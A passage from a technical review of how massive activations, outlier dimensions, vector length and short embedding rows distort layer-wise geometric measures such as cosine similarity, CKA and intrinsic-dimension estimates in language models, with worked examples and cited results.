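Setting the same number of ordinary values to zero had no effect. The model therefore depends on the massive values but not on their variation between texts. Sun, Chen and colleagues compare them to the constant term in a linear equation. The damage is smaller in some networks. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that setting the six largest activations of Pythia-160M to zero reduced accuracy from 41 to 21 per cent, while setting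 six random activations to zero left it at about 41.

Replacing values with an average can still do harm. Delisle and Tan replaced each token's position along PC1 with the average over all tokens. Most tokens are ordinary, so this average gives tokens with massive activations a nearly ordinary value, which is closer to deleting the massive activation than to holding it fixed. Perplexity rose from 13 to 100 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 13 to about 4,600 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Using the average at the same position in other texts did not harm Llama, but Qwen's perplexity was still about 85. This agrees with the exclusion tests, since Llama's massive values are at a fixed position and many of Qwen's are not.

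Restoring massive values after removing them does not always bring the loss back down. Delisle and Tan removed the PC1 part from the output of the second feed-forward sublayer in Llama-3.1-8B, which raised the loss from 2.6 to 10.9. Putting the original PC1 value back in the middle layer lowered the loss only to 10.8, probably because the layers in between had already worked with altered inputs. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the same repair failed for the fourth feed-forward sublayer but worked for the fifth, where the removal had raised the loss only from 2.58 to 2.70. If a profile changes after such an intervention, the new profile describes an altered model, so the change is weak evidence about how the massive values affected the original measurement.

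Running a model without its BOS token is also an intervention, not just a choice of which tokens to analyse. In the Llama results, leaving BOS out of the analysis lowered the PC1 share to 2.9 per cent, whereas leaving it out of the input raised the share to 98.2 per cent.

### Excluding tokens, removing PC1 and clipping

Three corrections change only the measurement: excluding the affected tokens, subtracting PC1 from all hidden states, and clipping, which replaces every value beyond a limit with that limit.

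Results are easiest to interpret when tokens are excluded, because the remaining hidden states keep their original values. Exclusion usually removes only a few points out of hundreds from a within-prompt sample, but in a last-token sample it removes whole texts and changes the mix of final words, which can alter an estimate of intrinsic dimension. The result also applies only to the tokens that remain. When Delisle and Tan trained a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 without the hidden states with the largest norms and tested it on all tokens, its error was 3.5 times the total variance.

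Subtracting PC1 does not require a list of the affected tokens. One direction is usually enough because massive values keep nearly fixed proportions, so these tokens lie close to one line. But every layer has a first component, and in layers without massive activations, subtracting it removes ordinary structure that the profile is supposed to measure. In Pythia-160M, the subtraction would remove 93 per cent of the variance after the fourth layer and 5 per cent in the embeddings.

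Clipping limits each value separately, and the limit is hard to choose. In the LLaMA2-7B example, four values are massive, but the hundredth largest is still 10.6. A limit of 10 would change at least 100 values, most of them ordinary. A limit of 100 would change only five, but would leave the starting token with two coordinates of 100, giving its vector a length of about 141, compared with about 13 for a vector of 4,096 values of 0.2. Clipping also changes the proportions between the massive values, which changes the vector's direction.

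Clipping and subtracting PC1 also keep the affected tokens in the sample and give full weight to their remaining coordinates, even though normalisation shrinks those coordinates almost to nothing before the next sublayer receives them. Excluding the tokens avoids this problem, so it is the better default when they are few and easy to identify.

The length of a hidden state is a convenient criterion for exclusion, but it should not be applied separately in each layer. In Qwen3-8B-Base, Delisle and Tan removed all hidden states longer than a multiple of the median length. At layer 18 of 36, multiples of 5, 10 and 20 all removed the same 0.8 per cent of tokens and lowered the PC1 share from 99 to 3 per cent. At layer 30, multiples of 5 and 10 lowered it from 75 to 8 per cent, but a multiple of 20 removed nothing. A depth profile using a multiple of 20 would therefore jump from 3 to 75 per cent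 between the two layers because the filter no longer removed any tokens. Selecting the tokens once, in a middle layer where they stand out clearly, and excluding them from every layer prevents this.

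## Comparing layers when a few coordinates dominate

Outlier dimensions are large at nearly every token, so excluding the tokens with massive activations does not remove them. They affect every comparison between two hidden states and can make two layers that have little else in common look alike.

### Telling outlier dimensions from massive activations

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) give a directly applicable definition of an outlier dimension in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*. They ran 50,000 passages of 100 words through eight models. Within each layer, they ranked the absolute values of all coordinates over all passages and treated the top 1 per cent as extreme. They call a coordinate an outlier dimension if its median over the passages is extreme. Massive activations do not meet this criterion, because a few huge values hardly affect a median.

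In the last layer, the number of outlier dimensions ranged from 4 in OPT-13B to 38 in Qwen-14B, out of several thousand coordinates. Most of them were not outliers in earlier layers, so a list of outliers made at one layer does not work for a whole depth profile. The criterion also misses a coordinate that is very large at, for example, a third of the tokens and ordinary at the rest, because its median is ordinary. Such a coordinate can still account for most of the variance.

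Li and Subramani plot three numbers for each layer: the largest absolute value, the largest mean absolute value of any coordinate, and the largest standard deviation of any coordinate. The first two help to distinguish massive activations from outlier dimensions. If the maximum is huge but the means are ordinary, the layer has massive activations. A large mean suggests an outlier dimension. The standard deviation does not separate the two, because a few enormous values can raise it as much as a wide spread over all tokens can.

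Some models depend heavily on these coordinates. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) set the normalisation scale and bias of one coordinate to zero in all 12 layers of RoBERTa, a total of 24 parameters. The model's loss rose almost fourfold, whereas removing the same number of randomly chosen parameters had almost no effect. When Macocco and colleagues set the last-layer outlier dimensions to zero, next-token prediction accuracy fell from 49.9 to 32.2 per cent in Qwen-14B, but only from 42.7 to 42.5 per cent in OPT-13B.

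In most of the eight models, the last-layer outlier dimensions raise the scores of common words such as "the". The similarity of two last-layer hidden states therefore partly reflects whether the model expects a common word after both texts. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti et al., 2022) had already linked outlier dimensions to word frequency in BERT, but removing them made BERT predict frequent words more often rather than less. The two studies used different models and criteria, so their outlier dimensions may not be the same kind of coordinate.

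### How one coordinate can determine the cosine

The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is a sum with one term for each coordinate:

cos(u, v) = u₁v₁/(|u||v|) + u₂v₂/(|u||v|) + …

Suppose hidden states have 100 independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, and one more with mean 30 and variance 1. The extra coordinate contributes about 900/1,001, or 0.90, to the cosine similarity of a random pair, and the other hundred contribute about zero on average. Every pair then has a cosine similarity near 0.9, although the hidden states are unrelated.

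In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) computed these terms from 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens for GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, each with 12 layers and 768 coordinates. They called the coordinates with the largest terms rogue dimensions. They then removed these coordinates, recomputed the cosines, and measured how well the new cosines predicted the original ones across pairs. In the table, r² is the fraction of the variation in the original cosines that the new ones account for.

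| Last layer of | Mean cosine | Share from largest coordinate | Share from three largest | r² without the largest | r² without the three largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| BERT | 0.370 | 68.6% | 69.6% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| RoBERTa | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| XLNet | 0.884 | 97.3% | 97.8% | 0.03 | 0.02 |

GPT-2's largest coordinate supplies three quarters of the mean cosine, but removing it hardly changes which pairs are similar because, like the coordinate with mean 30, it adds nearly the same amount to every pair. The next two coordinates contribute less to the mean but account for most of the differences between pairs. In XLNet, one coordinate both raises the mean cosine and accounts for most of the differences. Its mean value is 180, while the other coordinates average about −0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.77. The last column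 may be unreliable, because the published r² values for removing three and five coordinates are identical in every transformer layer, so one set may be a copy of the other.

The same few coordinates produced a well-known depth profile. In XLNet, the mean cosine rose from 0.04 at the embeddings to 0.98 at layer 11. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five coordinates that contributed most to it, the mean cosine stayed below 0.25 in every layer of all four models. They also repeated an analysis by Kawin Ethayarajh, who had found that in late layers, occurrences of the same word in two contexts were hardly more similar than two random words. Without the five coordinates, occurrences of the same word were clearly more similar than random words in every layer.

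Rogue dimensions can include massive activations as well as outlier dimensions. In layer 9 of GPT-2, removing the three coordinates with the highest variance left an r² of only 0.002 for Euclidean distance. The texts had 128 tokens, so about 1.6 per cent of random pairs include a first token. First tokens have massive activations in GPT-2, and their distances to other tokens are so large that they probably account for almost all the variation in distance.

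Averaging over tokens can also turn a massive activation into an outlier dimension. If one token in every 20-token sentence has the value 3,000 at the same coordinate, every sentence average has about 150 there. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) found cosines of about 1.000 between averaged hidden states for almost any two words, including random ones, and traced them to a single early token. He then left out the first position before averaging.

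### Two definitions of anisotropy

Papers use "anisotropy" for two properties. One is the mean cosine between random pairs of hidden states, which is high when the cloud of states lies far from the origin relative to its width. The other is the share of variance along the top direction, which is high when the cloud is elongated. Subtracting the mean centers the cloud at the origin but doesn't change how elongated it is.

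The table shows three clouds. Each has 100 coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, plus one extra coordinate.

| Extra coordinate | Mean cosine | Mean cosine after centring | Top direction's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 30, variance 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Mean 0, variance 900 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Mean 30, variance 900 | about 0.4 | 0 | 0.90 |

In the second cloud, two points usually have a cosine near 1 if they are on the same side of the origin and near −1 if they are on opposite sides. These values average to zero, so the cloud is perfectly isotropic by the mean cosine, even though one coordinate determines almost every comparison. A mean cosine near zero after centring therefore does not show that the problem is gone. Timkey and van Schijndel found that centring lowered the mean cosine in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, but that one to three coordinates still determined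 which pairs were similar.

### What standardising changes

Standardising subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so every coordinate has variance 1. To test whether this helps, Timkey and van Schijndel compared the cosines between pairs of words with human similarity ratings. They used four collections of ratings with 4,577 word pairs in total and represented each word by its average hidden state over 200 to 500 sentences.

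Before correction, the late layers agreed poorly with the ratings, and earlier studies had taken this as a sign that these layers lose word meaning and specialise in prediction. Standardising improved agreement in nearly all layers except the early ones of BERT, and the late layers then did at least as well as the middle ones. The apparent decline with depth was therefore due to a few coordinates. Centring alone helped in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. Removing the top seven principal components generally improved agreement, but it remained poor in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

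Another correction replaces each value with its rank among the coordinates of the same vector. A coordinate with the value 3,000 then counts only as the largest, no matter how far it exceeds the others. Ranking helped in every layer of all four models, though often less than standardising.

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) tested this idea on 19 models and seven data sets of sentence pairs, comparing cosine with 18 other measures, including rank correlation. Nine models had more than 1 per cent of their variance in a single coordinate. For these, the rank measure improved the correlation with the reference labels by an average of 0.053 over cosine's 0.324. For the other ten, the best alternative improved on cosine by only 0.001. The variance share of the top coordinate predicted the size of the improvement, with a rank correlation of 0.86 across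 the 19 models.

Removing the top ten principal directions raised the cosine's average correlation in the nine concentrated models from 0.324 to 0.417 and eliminated 87 per cent of the alternatives' advantage. Removing ten random directions eliminated only 10 per cent, so having fewer dimensions does not explain the result. In the ten evenly spread models, removing the top directions lowered the cosine's correlation by 0.014, because those directions held useful information in these models. Parupudi measured one set of sentence vectors per model, not a depth profile, but the top coordinate's share of the variance is easy to compute in every layer.

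Better agreement with human ratings shows that a corrected measure recovers word or sentence meaning, but not that the model gives all coordinates equal weight. A coordinate's weight in the cosine is a poor guide to its importance for the model. Timkey and van Schijndel set single coordinates to zero in the last four layers and found that the ones that most affected the cosine were not the ones that most affected predictions. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dominant coordinates barely changed the predictions.

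### Comparing two layers with CKA

Researchers often compare whole layers with centred kernel alignment (CKA). Pass N texts through the model and collect one hidden state per text at each of two layers. After centring, compute the dot product of every pair of hidden states in the first layer and arrange the results in an N × N matrix K. Do the same for the second layer to get L. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity of the two matrices, treated as long lists of numbers:

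CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ · ‖L‖)

where ⟨K, L⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result is 1 if both layers have the same pattern of dot products. As Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, explain, rotating a layer's hidden states or multiplying them all by one number leaves CKA unchanged. Rescaling individual coordinates does change it, so standardising can give a different value.

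An equivalent formula uses covariances:

CKA = ‖C_XY‖² / (‖C_XX‖ · ‖C_YY‖)

where C_XY contains the covariances between the coordinates of the two layers, and C_XX and C_YY those within each layer. This formula squares variances, so large ones count for much more than their share.

Suppose two layers share one direction with variance 900, and each also has 100 directions with variance 1 that are unrelated to those of the other layer. The numerator is 900², or 810,000. Each factor in the denominator is the square root of 810,000 + 100, so

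CKA = 810,000 / 810,100 = 0.9999

Without the shared direction, the true CKA is zero. A much smaller shared direction also gives a high CKA. With a variance of 30, it holds only 23 per cent of the total variance, but CKA is 0.9.

A dominant direction can also make CKA far too low. Suppose two layers are identical in all 100 directions, but in one layer 1 per cent of the hidden states are displaced far enough to add a new direction of variance 900, as in the earlier example. CKA is then 100 / (10 × 900), or 0.01, although 99 per cent of the hidden states are the same in both layers. Murphy and colleagues report that Davari, Horoi and others demonstrated this weakness in work from 2022 and 2023, including *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*. Moving a subset of points can change CKA to almost any value without changing what the network does.

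Together, the two errors can produce a block in a map of CKA between all pairs of layers. Layers with the same massive activations share a dominant direction, so they look nearly identical. Layers before the massive activations appear or after they disappear look unrelated to them, even if the ordinary tokens have changed little.

### Why small samples raise CKA

CKA is also too high when the number of texts is small compared with the number of dimensions. Murphy and colleagues quote an approximation for unrelated random data. If both layers have P equally strong dimensions, it reduces to

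CKA ≈ P / (P + N + 1)

For 100 dimensions and 1,000 texts, this is 100/1,101, or about 0.09, although the true value is zero. In real hidden states the dimensions are not equally strong, so P is roughly the participation ratio. With a participation ratio of 100, the bias is about 1 per cent for the last tokens of 10,000 texts, but 17 per cent for a single prompt of 500 tokens. The bias also changes with depth if the participation ratio does, so a peak in dimension can raise CKA slightly in the same layers.

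This bias has the same cause as the participation ratio's bias in small samples. The diagonals of K and L contain the product of each hidden state with itself, which is always positive, so the diagonals match even if the layers are unrelated. Debiased CKA leaves out the diagonals and adjusts the centring accordingly. Its values range from −1 to 1 and average about zero for unrelated data. When Murphy and colleagues compared random matrices with 1,024 rows and up to 250,000 columns, debiased CKA stayed near zero throughout.

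They also compared brain scans of people looking at 720 images with the layers of an image network. When they shuffled the images so that each scan was paired with the wrong one, standard CKA fell only slightly, while debiased CKA fell to zero. The same control works for two layers of a language model. Shuffling the order of the texts in one layer leaves only similarity that does not depend on their content.

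Debiasing does not remove the effect of a dominant direction. In the example with a shared variance of 900, debiased CKA is still 0.9999 because that direction also affects products between different hidden states. Debiasing can weaken the influence of a single displaced token, which acts largely through its product with itself. If the sample contains two displaced tokens, the large product between them remains.

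### Comparing neighbours instead of dot products

Cheng and colleagues preferred a measure called information imbalance, which uses ranks of neighbours. For each hidden state, one finds its nearest neighbour in layer A and looks up how near that neighbour is in layer B, as a rank from 1 to N − 1. Then

Δ(A → B) = (2/N) × average rank in B

The result is close to zero if nearest neighbours in A are also near in B, and about one if the two layers are unrelated. For 10,000 texts, a value of 0.1 means that a text's nearest neighbour in A is on average its 500th nearest in B.

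Unlike CKA, information imbalance can differ between the two directions. Suppose layer A contains two independent coordinates and layer B contains only one of them. Points that are close in A are also close in B, so Δ(A → B) is low, but points that are close in B can be far apart in A, so Δ(B → A) is higher. Cheng and colleagues chose the measure partly because of this asymmetry. They also tried neighbourhood overlap, representational similarity analysis and linear CKA, but only CKA gave interpretable results. When they used CKA to repeat their comparison of layers from different models, they found broadly the same pattern.

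Using ranks limits the influence of very large distances, but Cheng and colleagues still find the neighbours by Euclidean distance. If one coordinate varies far more than the others, two points can be neighbours only if they are close in that coordinate. The table compares CKA and information imbalance for the examples above, with 10,000 points. The information imbalance values are approximate calculations.

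| Relation between the two layers | CKA | Information imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0 | 1 |
| Unrelated except for one shared direction of variance 900 | 0.9999 | about 0.1 |
| Identical, except that 1% of points are displaced in one layer | 0.01 | about 0.02 |

Information imbalance is robust to the displaced points, because most points keep their nearest neighbour. It is much less reliable when a dominant direction varies over all points. Cheng and colleagues count a later layer as well predicted by an earlier one when the imbalance is below 0.1, and a shared outlier dimension could bring two otherwise unrelated layers close to that limit. Standardising the coordinates before searching for neighbours would show whether this has happened.

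### What each correction preserves

| Correction | What it preserves | What it loses | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | All distances and variances | The shared offset | One direction has a very large variance |
| Standardising each coordinate | Correlations between coordinates | Differences in mean and variance | The dominant direction is spread over many coordinates |
| Removing top components | Everything at right angles to them | All variation along them | The top components contain useful information |
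| Ranking coordinates within a vector | The order of its values | The size of its values | An outlier always takes the top or bottom rank |
| Ranking neighbours | Which points are nearer | How much nearer they are | One coordinate decides which points are neighbours |

Standardising works best when the dominant direction lies along one or a few coordinates. If a direction of variance 900 is instead spread evenly over 100 coordinates that would otherwise each have variance 1, each coordinate has variance 10. Standardising reduces each variance to 1, but the top direction still holds 90 per cent of the total because the coordinates remain strongly correlated. Removing the top component would solve this problem.

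Standardising also works poorly with massive activations. If one token in 1,000 has the value 3,000 at a coordinate where the others are near zero, the standard deviation is about 95. After standardising, this token is still about 32 standard deviations from the mean, and differences between the other tokens shrink by a factor of 95. Excluding such tokens before computing means and standard deviations works better.

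Standardising can also amplify unimportant variation, because it gives a coordinate that barely varies the same weight as every other. This can change the nearest neighbours and therefore the estimated intrinsic dimension. A profile computed from standardised hidden states describes a differently shaped point cloud, so it should accompany the raw profile rather than replace it.

### Tests on language models

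*LastOPD* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of how large activations affect CKA in current language models. It trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to imitate the hidden states of a larger one, Qwen3-4B. Before training, CKA between the middle layers of the two models averaged 0.98 and varied little between pairs of layers. Yet the small model solved only 24 per cent of a set of mathematics problems, while the larger one solved 83 per cent.

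The high values came from a few coordinates with massive activations. After Yang and colleagues removed these coordinates, the best-matching layers of the two models lay closer to the same relative depth. The match between the last layers was weak, at 0.38. For training, they used a fixed matrix to map the smaller model's hidden states to the larger model's width, then computed the cosine between the two. Removing the coordinates lowered this cosine from 0.88 to 0.29.

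However, correcting the measure did not make it a better training target. Training on all layers raised the small model's accuracy at first and then reduced it to 11 per cent. With the massive coordinates left out, accuracy ended at 6 per cent. A corrected similarity reflects more of the coordinates, but it is not necessarily a better measure of whether two layers perform the same function.

In the study by Cárdenas Piepereit, CKA was misleading in the other direction. Between the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5, it was about 0.01 for the trained models and 0.8 for untrained copies. A measure based on shared nearest neighbours was higher for the trained models, as expected, at 0.18 to 0.30 compared with 0.05 to 0.06 for the untrained ones. He attributes the reversal in CKA to large activations in the trained models, which fits the example of a dominant direction in only one layer.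 But the high CKA for the untrained models may be due to the small sample. The study used only 24 pairs of words or concepts, and with 48 points and at least 768 equally strong dimensions, unrelated data would score about 0.94. The experiment is too small to separate this effect from that of large activations.

Neither study tests a depth profile within one model. No one seems to have published a map of CKA between the layers of a single language model before and after removing outliers, although researchers draw practical conclusions from uncorrected maps. In *A Sliding Layer Merging Method for Efficient Depth-Wise Pruning in LLMs*, Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025) computed linear CKA between the layers of LLaMA2-7B, Vicuna-7B and LLaMA3-8B. They found a block of very similar middle layers, which they interpreted as redundancy, while the first two layers and the last one differed from the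 rest.

In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear at layer 2 and disappear at layer 31 of 32, so a direction shared by the layers in between could produce almost the same block. But neighbouring layers would be similar anyway, because each only adds an update to the residual stream. Ding and colleagues reduced LLaMA2-7B by 20 per cent by merging layers and kept about 93 per cent of its average accuracy, so some redundancy is real. This is only weak evidence for the CKA map, because they chose which layers to merge using the cosine similarity of the final hidden states.

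Recomputing the map without the tokens that have massive activations, using standardised coordinates and debiased CKA, would separate the two explanations. If the block remains, it reflects the ordinary tokens. Its edges provide another check. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, a block caused by massive activations should begin at layers 4 and 5, where those activations first appear, not at layer 2.

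## Accounting for vector length

Hidden states tend to get longer from layer to layer, even at tokens without massive activations. Most geometric measures do not change if every vector in a layer grows by the same factor, but differences in length within a layer can have a large effect. A few hundred short vectors can raise an estimate of intrinsic dimension severalfold.

### How hidden states grow with depth

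In an early measurement, from 2023, the hidden states of the 48-layer GPT-2 XL grew in length by about 4.5 per cent per layer between layers 5 and 41, or almost fivefold in total. The measurement excludes the first token, whose length changes differently across layers. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that length grew by a factor of 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and 4.3 in the older GPT-2 Small over the layers it analysed.

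Vector length does not always grow steadily with depth. In Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) found that lengths were fairly stable over the first three quarters of the layers and rose sharply in the last quarter. In the 2023 comparison, lengths fell in some models from the research group EleutherAI, although *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) found that they grew in two others, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, when measured on a million tokens of Wikipedia text.

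Growth is a natural result of adding updates to the residual stream. If a layer adds the update u to the hidden state h, the new length follows from

|h + u|² = |h|² + 2 h·u + |u|²

An update at right angles to h makes the middle term zero but still lengthens the vector. If all updates are equally long, the length grows roughly like the square root of the number of layers when each update is at right angles to the hidden state, and in proportion to the number of layers when they all point the same way. For the length to grow by a constant percentage per layer, the updates must get longer too. To add 4.5 per cent, an update at right angles has to be 30 per cent as long as the hidden state, whereas one in the same direction has to be only 4.5 per cent as long. In GPT-2 XL, updates at right angles would have produced far less growth than was measured, so the real updates point partly in the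 direction of the hidden state.

An update of a given size turns a longer hidden state by a smaller angle. An update of length 10, at right angles to the hidden state, turns a state of length 20 by 27 degrees but a state of length 200 by only 3 degrees. *SiameseNorm* (2026) describes this as a weakness of models that normalise only the copy entering each sublayer. Models that normalise the residual stream itself limit its scale.

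### What a common factor leaves unchanged

Suppose every hidden state x in a layer becomes cx, where c is the same positive number for all of them.

- **Neighbour distances.** The distance between two hidden states becomes |cx − cy| = c|x − y|. Every point keeps its neighbours in the same order, and c cancels in r₂/r₁, so TwoNN and Levina–Bickel give the same estimate. GRIDE's probability density, which *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) also uses, depends on the data only through a ratio of distances. The same value of d therefore remains the most likely.
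- **Variance.** Each eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is multiplied by c², and so is their sum. The shares of variance stay the same, and with them the PC1 share, component counts, participation ratio and matrix entropy.
- **CKA.** The matrix K of dot products becomes c²K. The factor c² appears in both ⟨K, L⟩ and ‖K‖ and cancels. The two layers can even have different factors.

Absolute quantities do change, including raw distances, total variance and fixed limits such as the magnitude of 100 in the definition of massive activations.

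Adding the same amount to every distance has a very different effect from multiplying every distance by the same amount. The table assumes that all points in a layer have the same two neighbour distances.

| Change | Nearest neighbour | Second nearest | Ratio | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10.5 | 1.05 | 20 |
| Both distances multiplied by 5 | 50 | 52.5 | 1.05 | 20 |
| 40 added to both distances | 50 | 50.5 | 1.01 | 100 |

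The nearest neighbour ends up at distance 50 in both cases, but the dimension estimate stays at 20 in one and rises to 100 in the other. A plot of growing distances is therefore of little use for judging dimension unless it also shows how the ratios change.

### Does growth raise the estimated dimension?

Schulte and Rügamer argue that longer vectors drive the rise in estimated dimension. They measured vector lengths, neighbour distances and GRIDE estimates for the last tokens of 10,000 WikiText prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. The average distances to the first through the 64th neighbour grew with depth and closely followed average vector length. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew "by similar amounts", which pushed their ratios towards one and raised the estimates. In later layers, the farther neighbours moved away slightly faster and the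 estimates fell a little.

The last step is correct if "similar amounts" means that about the same amount is added to each distance, as in the bottom row of the table. But longer vectors alone multiply all distances by the same factor, as in the middle row. This leaves the ratios between distances unchanged and the estimate at 20, so length growth can't explain why the ratios shrink.

Their other results also count against length as the cause. The hidden states keep getting longer in the later layers, where the estimated dimension falls. In the four convolutional image networks they studied, estimated dimension rises in the early layers although vector length tends to decrease with depth. The layers of those networks also differ in width, so the comparison is less controlled than one within a language model.

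Schulte and Rügamer reject cosine similarity as the cause because its average over pairs of last tokens hardly changes. However, the estimators use only a small fraction of those pairs. The 64 nearest neighbours of a hidden state make up 0.64 per cent of the other points in a sample of 10,000. If their cosines all fell by 0.3, the overall average would fall by only 0.002. For vectors of equal length L, the distance is

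|x − y| = L · √(2(1 − cos(x, y)))

L cancels in every ratio, so the dimension estimate depends entirely on the cosines between near neighbours.

Length and estimated dimension can still rise together because the same updates affect both. Suppose a layer adds an update of length 10 to every hidden state, in a direction specific to each text and at right angles to everything else. This adds 200 to every squared distance between texts. Distances of 10 and 10.5 become 17.3 and 17.6, which raises the estimate from about 20 to about 60. Hidden states of length 20 grow to 22.4. The estimate rises because the updates point in different directions, and the extra length is a by-product. This agrees with Schulte and Rügamer's suggestion that the model moves last tokens apart as it adds context.

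One can test the explanation by dividing all hidden states in each layer by that layer's average length. This makes the distance curves much flatter but leaves the dimension curve exactly the same. In their final interpretation, Schulte and Rügamer propose that dimension profiles reflect how variance spreads over directions, which this division also leaves unchanged.

### When tokens in a layer differ in length

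The proof no longer applies if each hidden state has its own factor. The squared distance between two vectors has one part for length and one for direction:

|x − y|² = (|x| − |y|)² + 2|x||y|(1 − cos(x, y))

Two vectors of length 100 and 110 with a cosine of 0.995 point in almost the same direction, but nearly half of their squared distance comes from the difference in length. That difference contributes 100, and the angle between the vectors contributes 110. Scaling both vectors to length one removes the contribution from length. Longer vectors also count for more in variance measures, since a vector three times as long contributes nine times as much to the uncentred total.

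Differences in vector length also matter for CKA when hidden states are averaged over tokens. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) averaged the hidden states of all tokens in each of 10,000 passages, so a token whose vector was ten times as long as another's had ten times the weight. They computed CKA between all pairs of layers and combined the results into an "effective depth", which ranges from one if all layers are alike to the number of layers if all are unrelated. For a model whose layers add equally strong, unrelated updates, it is slightly below two, because each hidden state contains all the earlier updates.

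In fifteen of sixteen models, effective depth was 20 to 44 per cent below this reference value, so layers resembled each other more than accumulation alone would explain. Gemma-3-12B was 18 per cent above it, but fell at least 27 per cent below when Gahtan and colleagues scaled every token's vector to unit length before averaging. The vector for its first token had been up to 11 times the normal length. CKA does not change when a whole layer is multiplied by the same factor, so growth of the residual stream could not have caused this reversal, but longer vectors counting for more in each passage's average could have. Effective depth is one number per model, so it does not show which pairs of layers changed.

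### Short vectors in token-embedding tables

Very short vectors can cause a larger error than long ones because they lie close to everything else. Suppose a table has one embedding per vocabulary token, and most rows have length 10 and are nearly perpendicular to each other. Two such rows are about 10√2, or 14, apart. A row of length 0.5 is near the origin, so it is only about 10 away from each of them. A group of these short rows forms a hub that contains the nearest neighbours of almost every other row.

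A long row's two nearest neighbours are then both in the hub, at almost the same distance. If their cosines with the long row are 0.05 and 0.04, their distances from it are 9.987 and 9.992. The ratio of these distances would, on its own, correspond to a dimension of about 2,000, however the other rows are arranged.

*A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (Quemy, 2026) tests this on models from GPT-2 to Moonshot's Kimi K3. It measures dimension with TwoNN and with the Levina–Bickel estimator at k = 5, before and after removing the shortest 10 per cent of rows. As a control, it removes a random 10 per cent instead. It also tests keeping all rows and scaling them to unit length. The table gives the Levina–Bickel estimates.

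| Embedding table | All rows | Random 10% removed | Shortest 10% removed | All rows at unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 27 | 29 | 10 | 11 |
| Pythia-410M | 25 | 27 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 32 | 35 | 9.9 | 10 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 34 | 37 | 10 | 10 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 78 | not reported | 15 | 15 |
| Pythia-12B | 122 | not reported | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-2 | 15 | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Gemma-4 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
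| Kimi K3 | 63 | 67 | 20 | 17 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 754 | 804 | 74 | 34 |
| GLM-4.7 | 71 | 77 | 18 | 90 |

The first column for Pythia reproduces an earlier published result in which dimension grew with model size, from 27 to 122. Removing the shortest rows reduces the range to about 10 to 17. The two largest models still have higher estimates than the four smaller ones, so a weak trend may remain, although Quemy calls the trimmed values flat. Removing random rows instead raised the estimate slightly in the tables with a strong hub, so having fewer rows does not explain the drop. The estimate for Gemma-4, whose rows all have the same length by construction, did not change.

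A hub of only a few short rows is enough to distort the estimate. When Quemy removed the shortest tenth of Pythia-160M's 50,304 rows but left in 27 padding rows, which do not correspond to any token, the estimate was still 26. Removing only those 27 rows did not help either, because other short rows then became the hub. In Qwen3.8-27B, the shortest tenth of rows contained the nearest neighbour of 99.7 per cent of the rest.

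The effect of removing short rows also depends on neighbourhood size. Quemy ran another group's dimension test on 4,000 GPT-2 tokens. Removing the shortest rows lowered the median estimate from 507 to 41 with small neighbourhoods, but raised it only from 46 to 57 with large ones. Distant neighbours are mostly outside the hub, so a large difference between the estimates for small and large neighbourhoods is a warning sign.

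### Why unit length fails for GLM-4.7

Setting all vectors to the same length moves the short rows away from the origin, and in most tables this worked about as well as removing them. GLM-4.7 has 485 rows of zero or near-zero length. According to Quemy, they share one direction, so at unit length they become practically one point. A token close to that point can then have copies from this group as all five of its nearest neighbours, at the same distance.

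Equal distances raise the Levina–Bickel estimate, which went from 71 to 90, while the TwoNN estimate fell from 40 to 15. Quemy writes that the copies lower the estimate, but his results support this only for TwoNN. The estimators probably differ because he excluded exact ties from TwoNN, which removed many of the tokens whose neighbours were copies. Removing the shortest tenth of rows before setting the rest to unit length gave 17 for Levina–Bickel and 16 for TwoNN, so combining the two corrections works where normalisation alone fails.

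In deeper layers, setting hidden states to unit length can also turn tokens with massive activations into near-copies of one another, so a researcher should exclude these tokens before normalizing. A sample from a single prompt may contain only a few of them, but a sample pooled over many texts can contain thousands.

### Whether the hub matters in later layers

Quemy measured only input embeddings, before any layer had processed them, and left what happens to these tokens in the residual stream to future work. The effect may be a different size in later layers, so his numbers should not be used to correct a whole depth profile.

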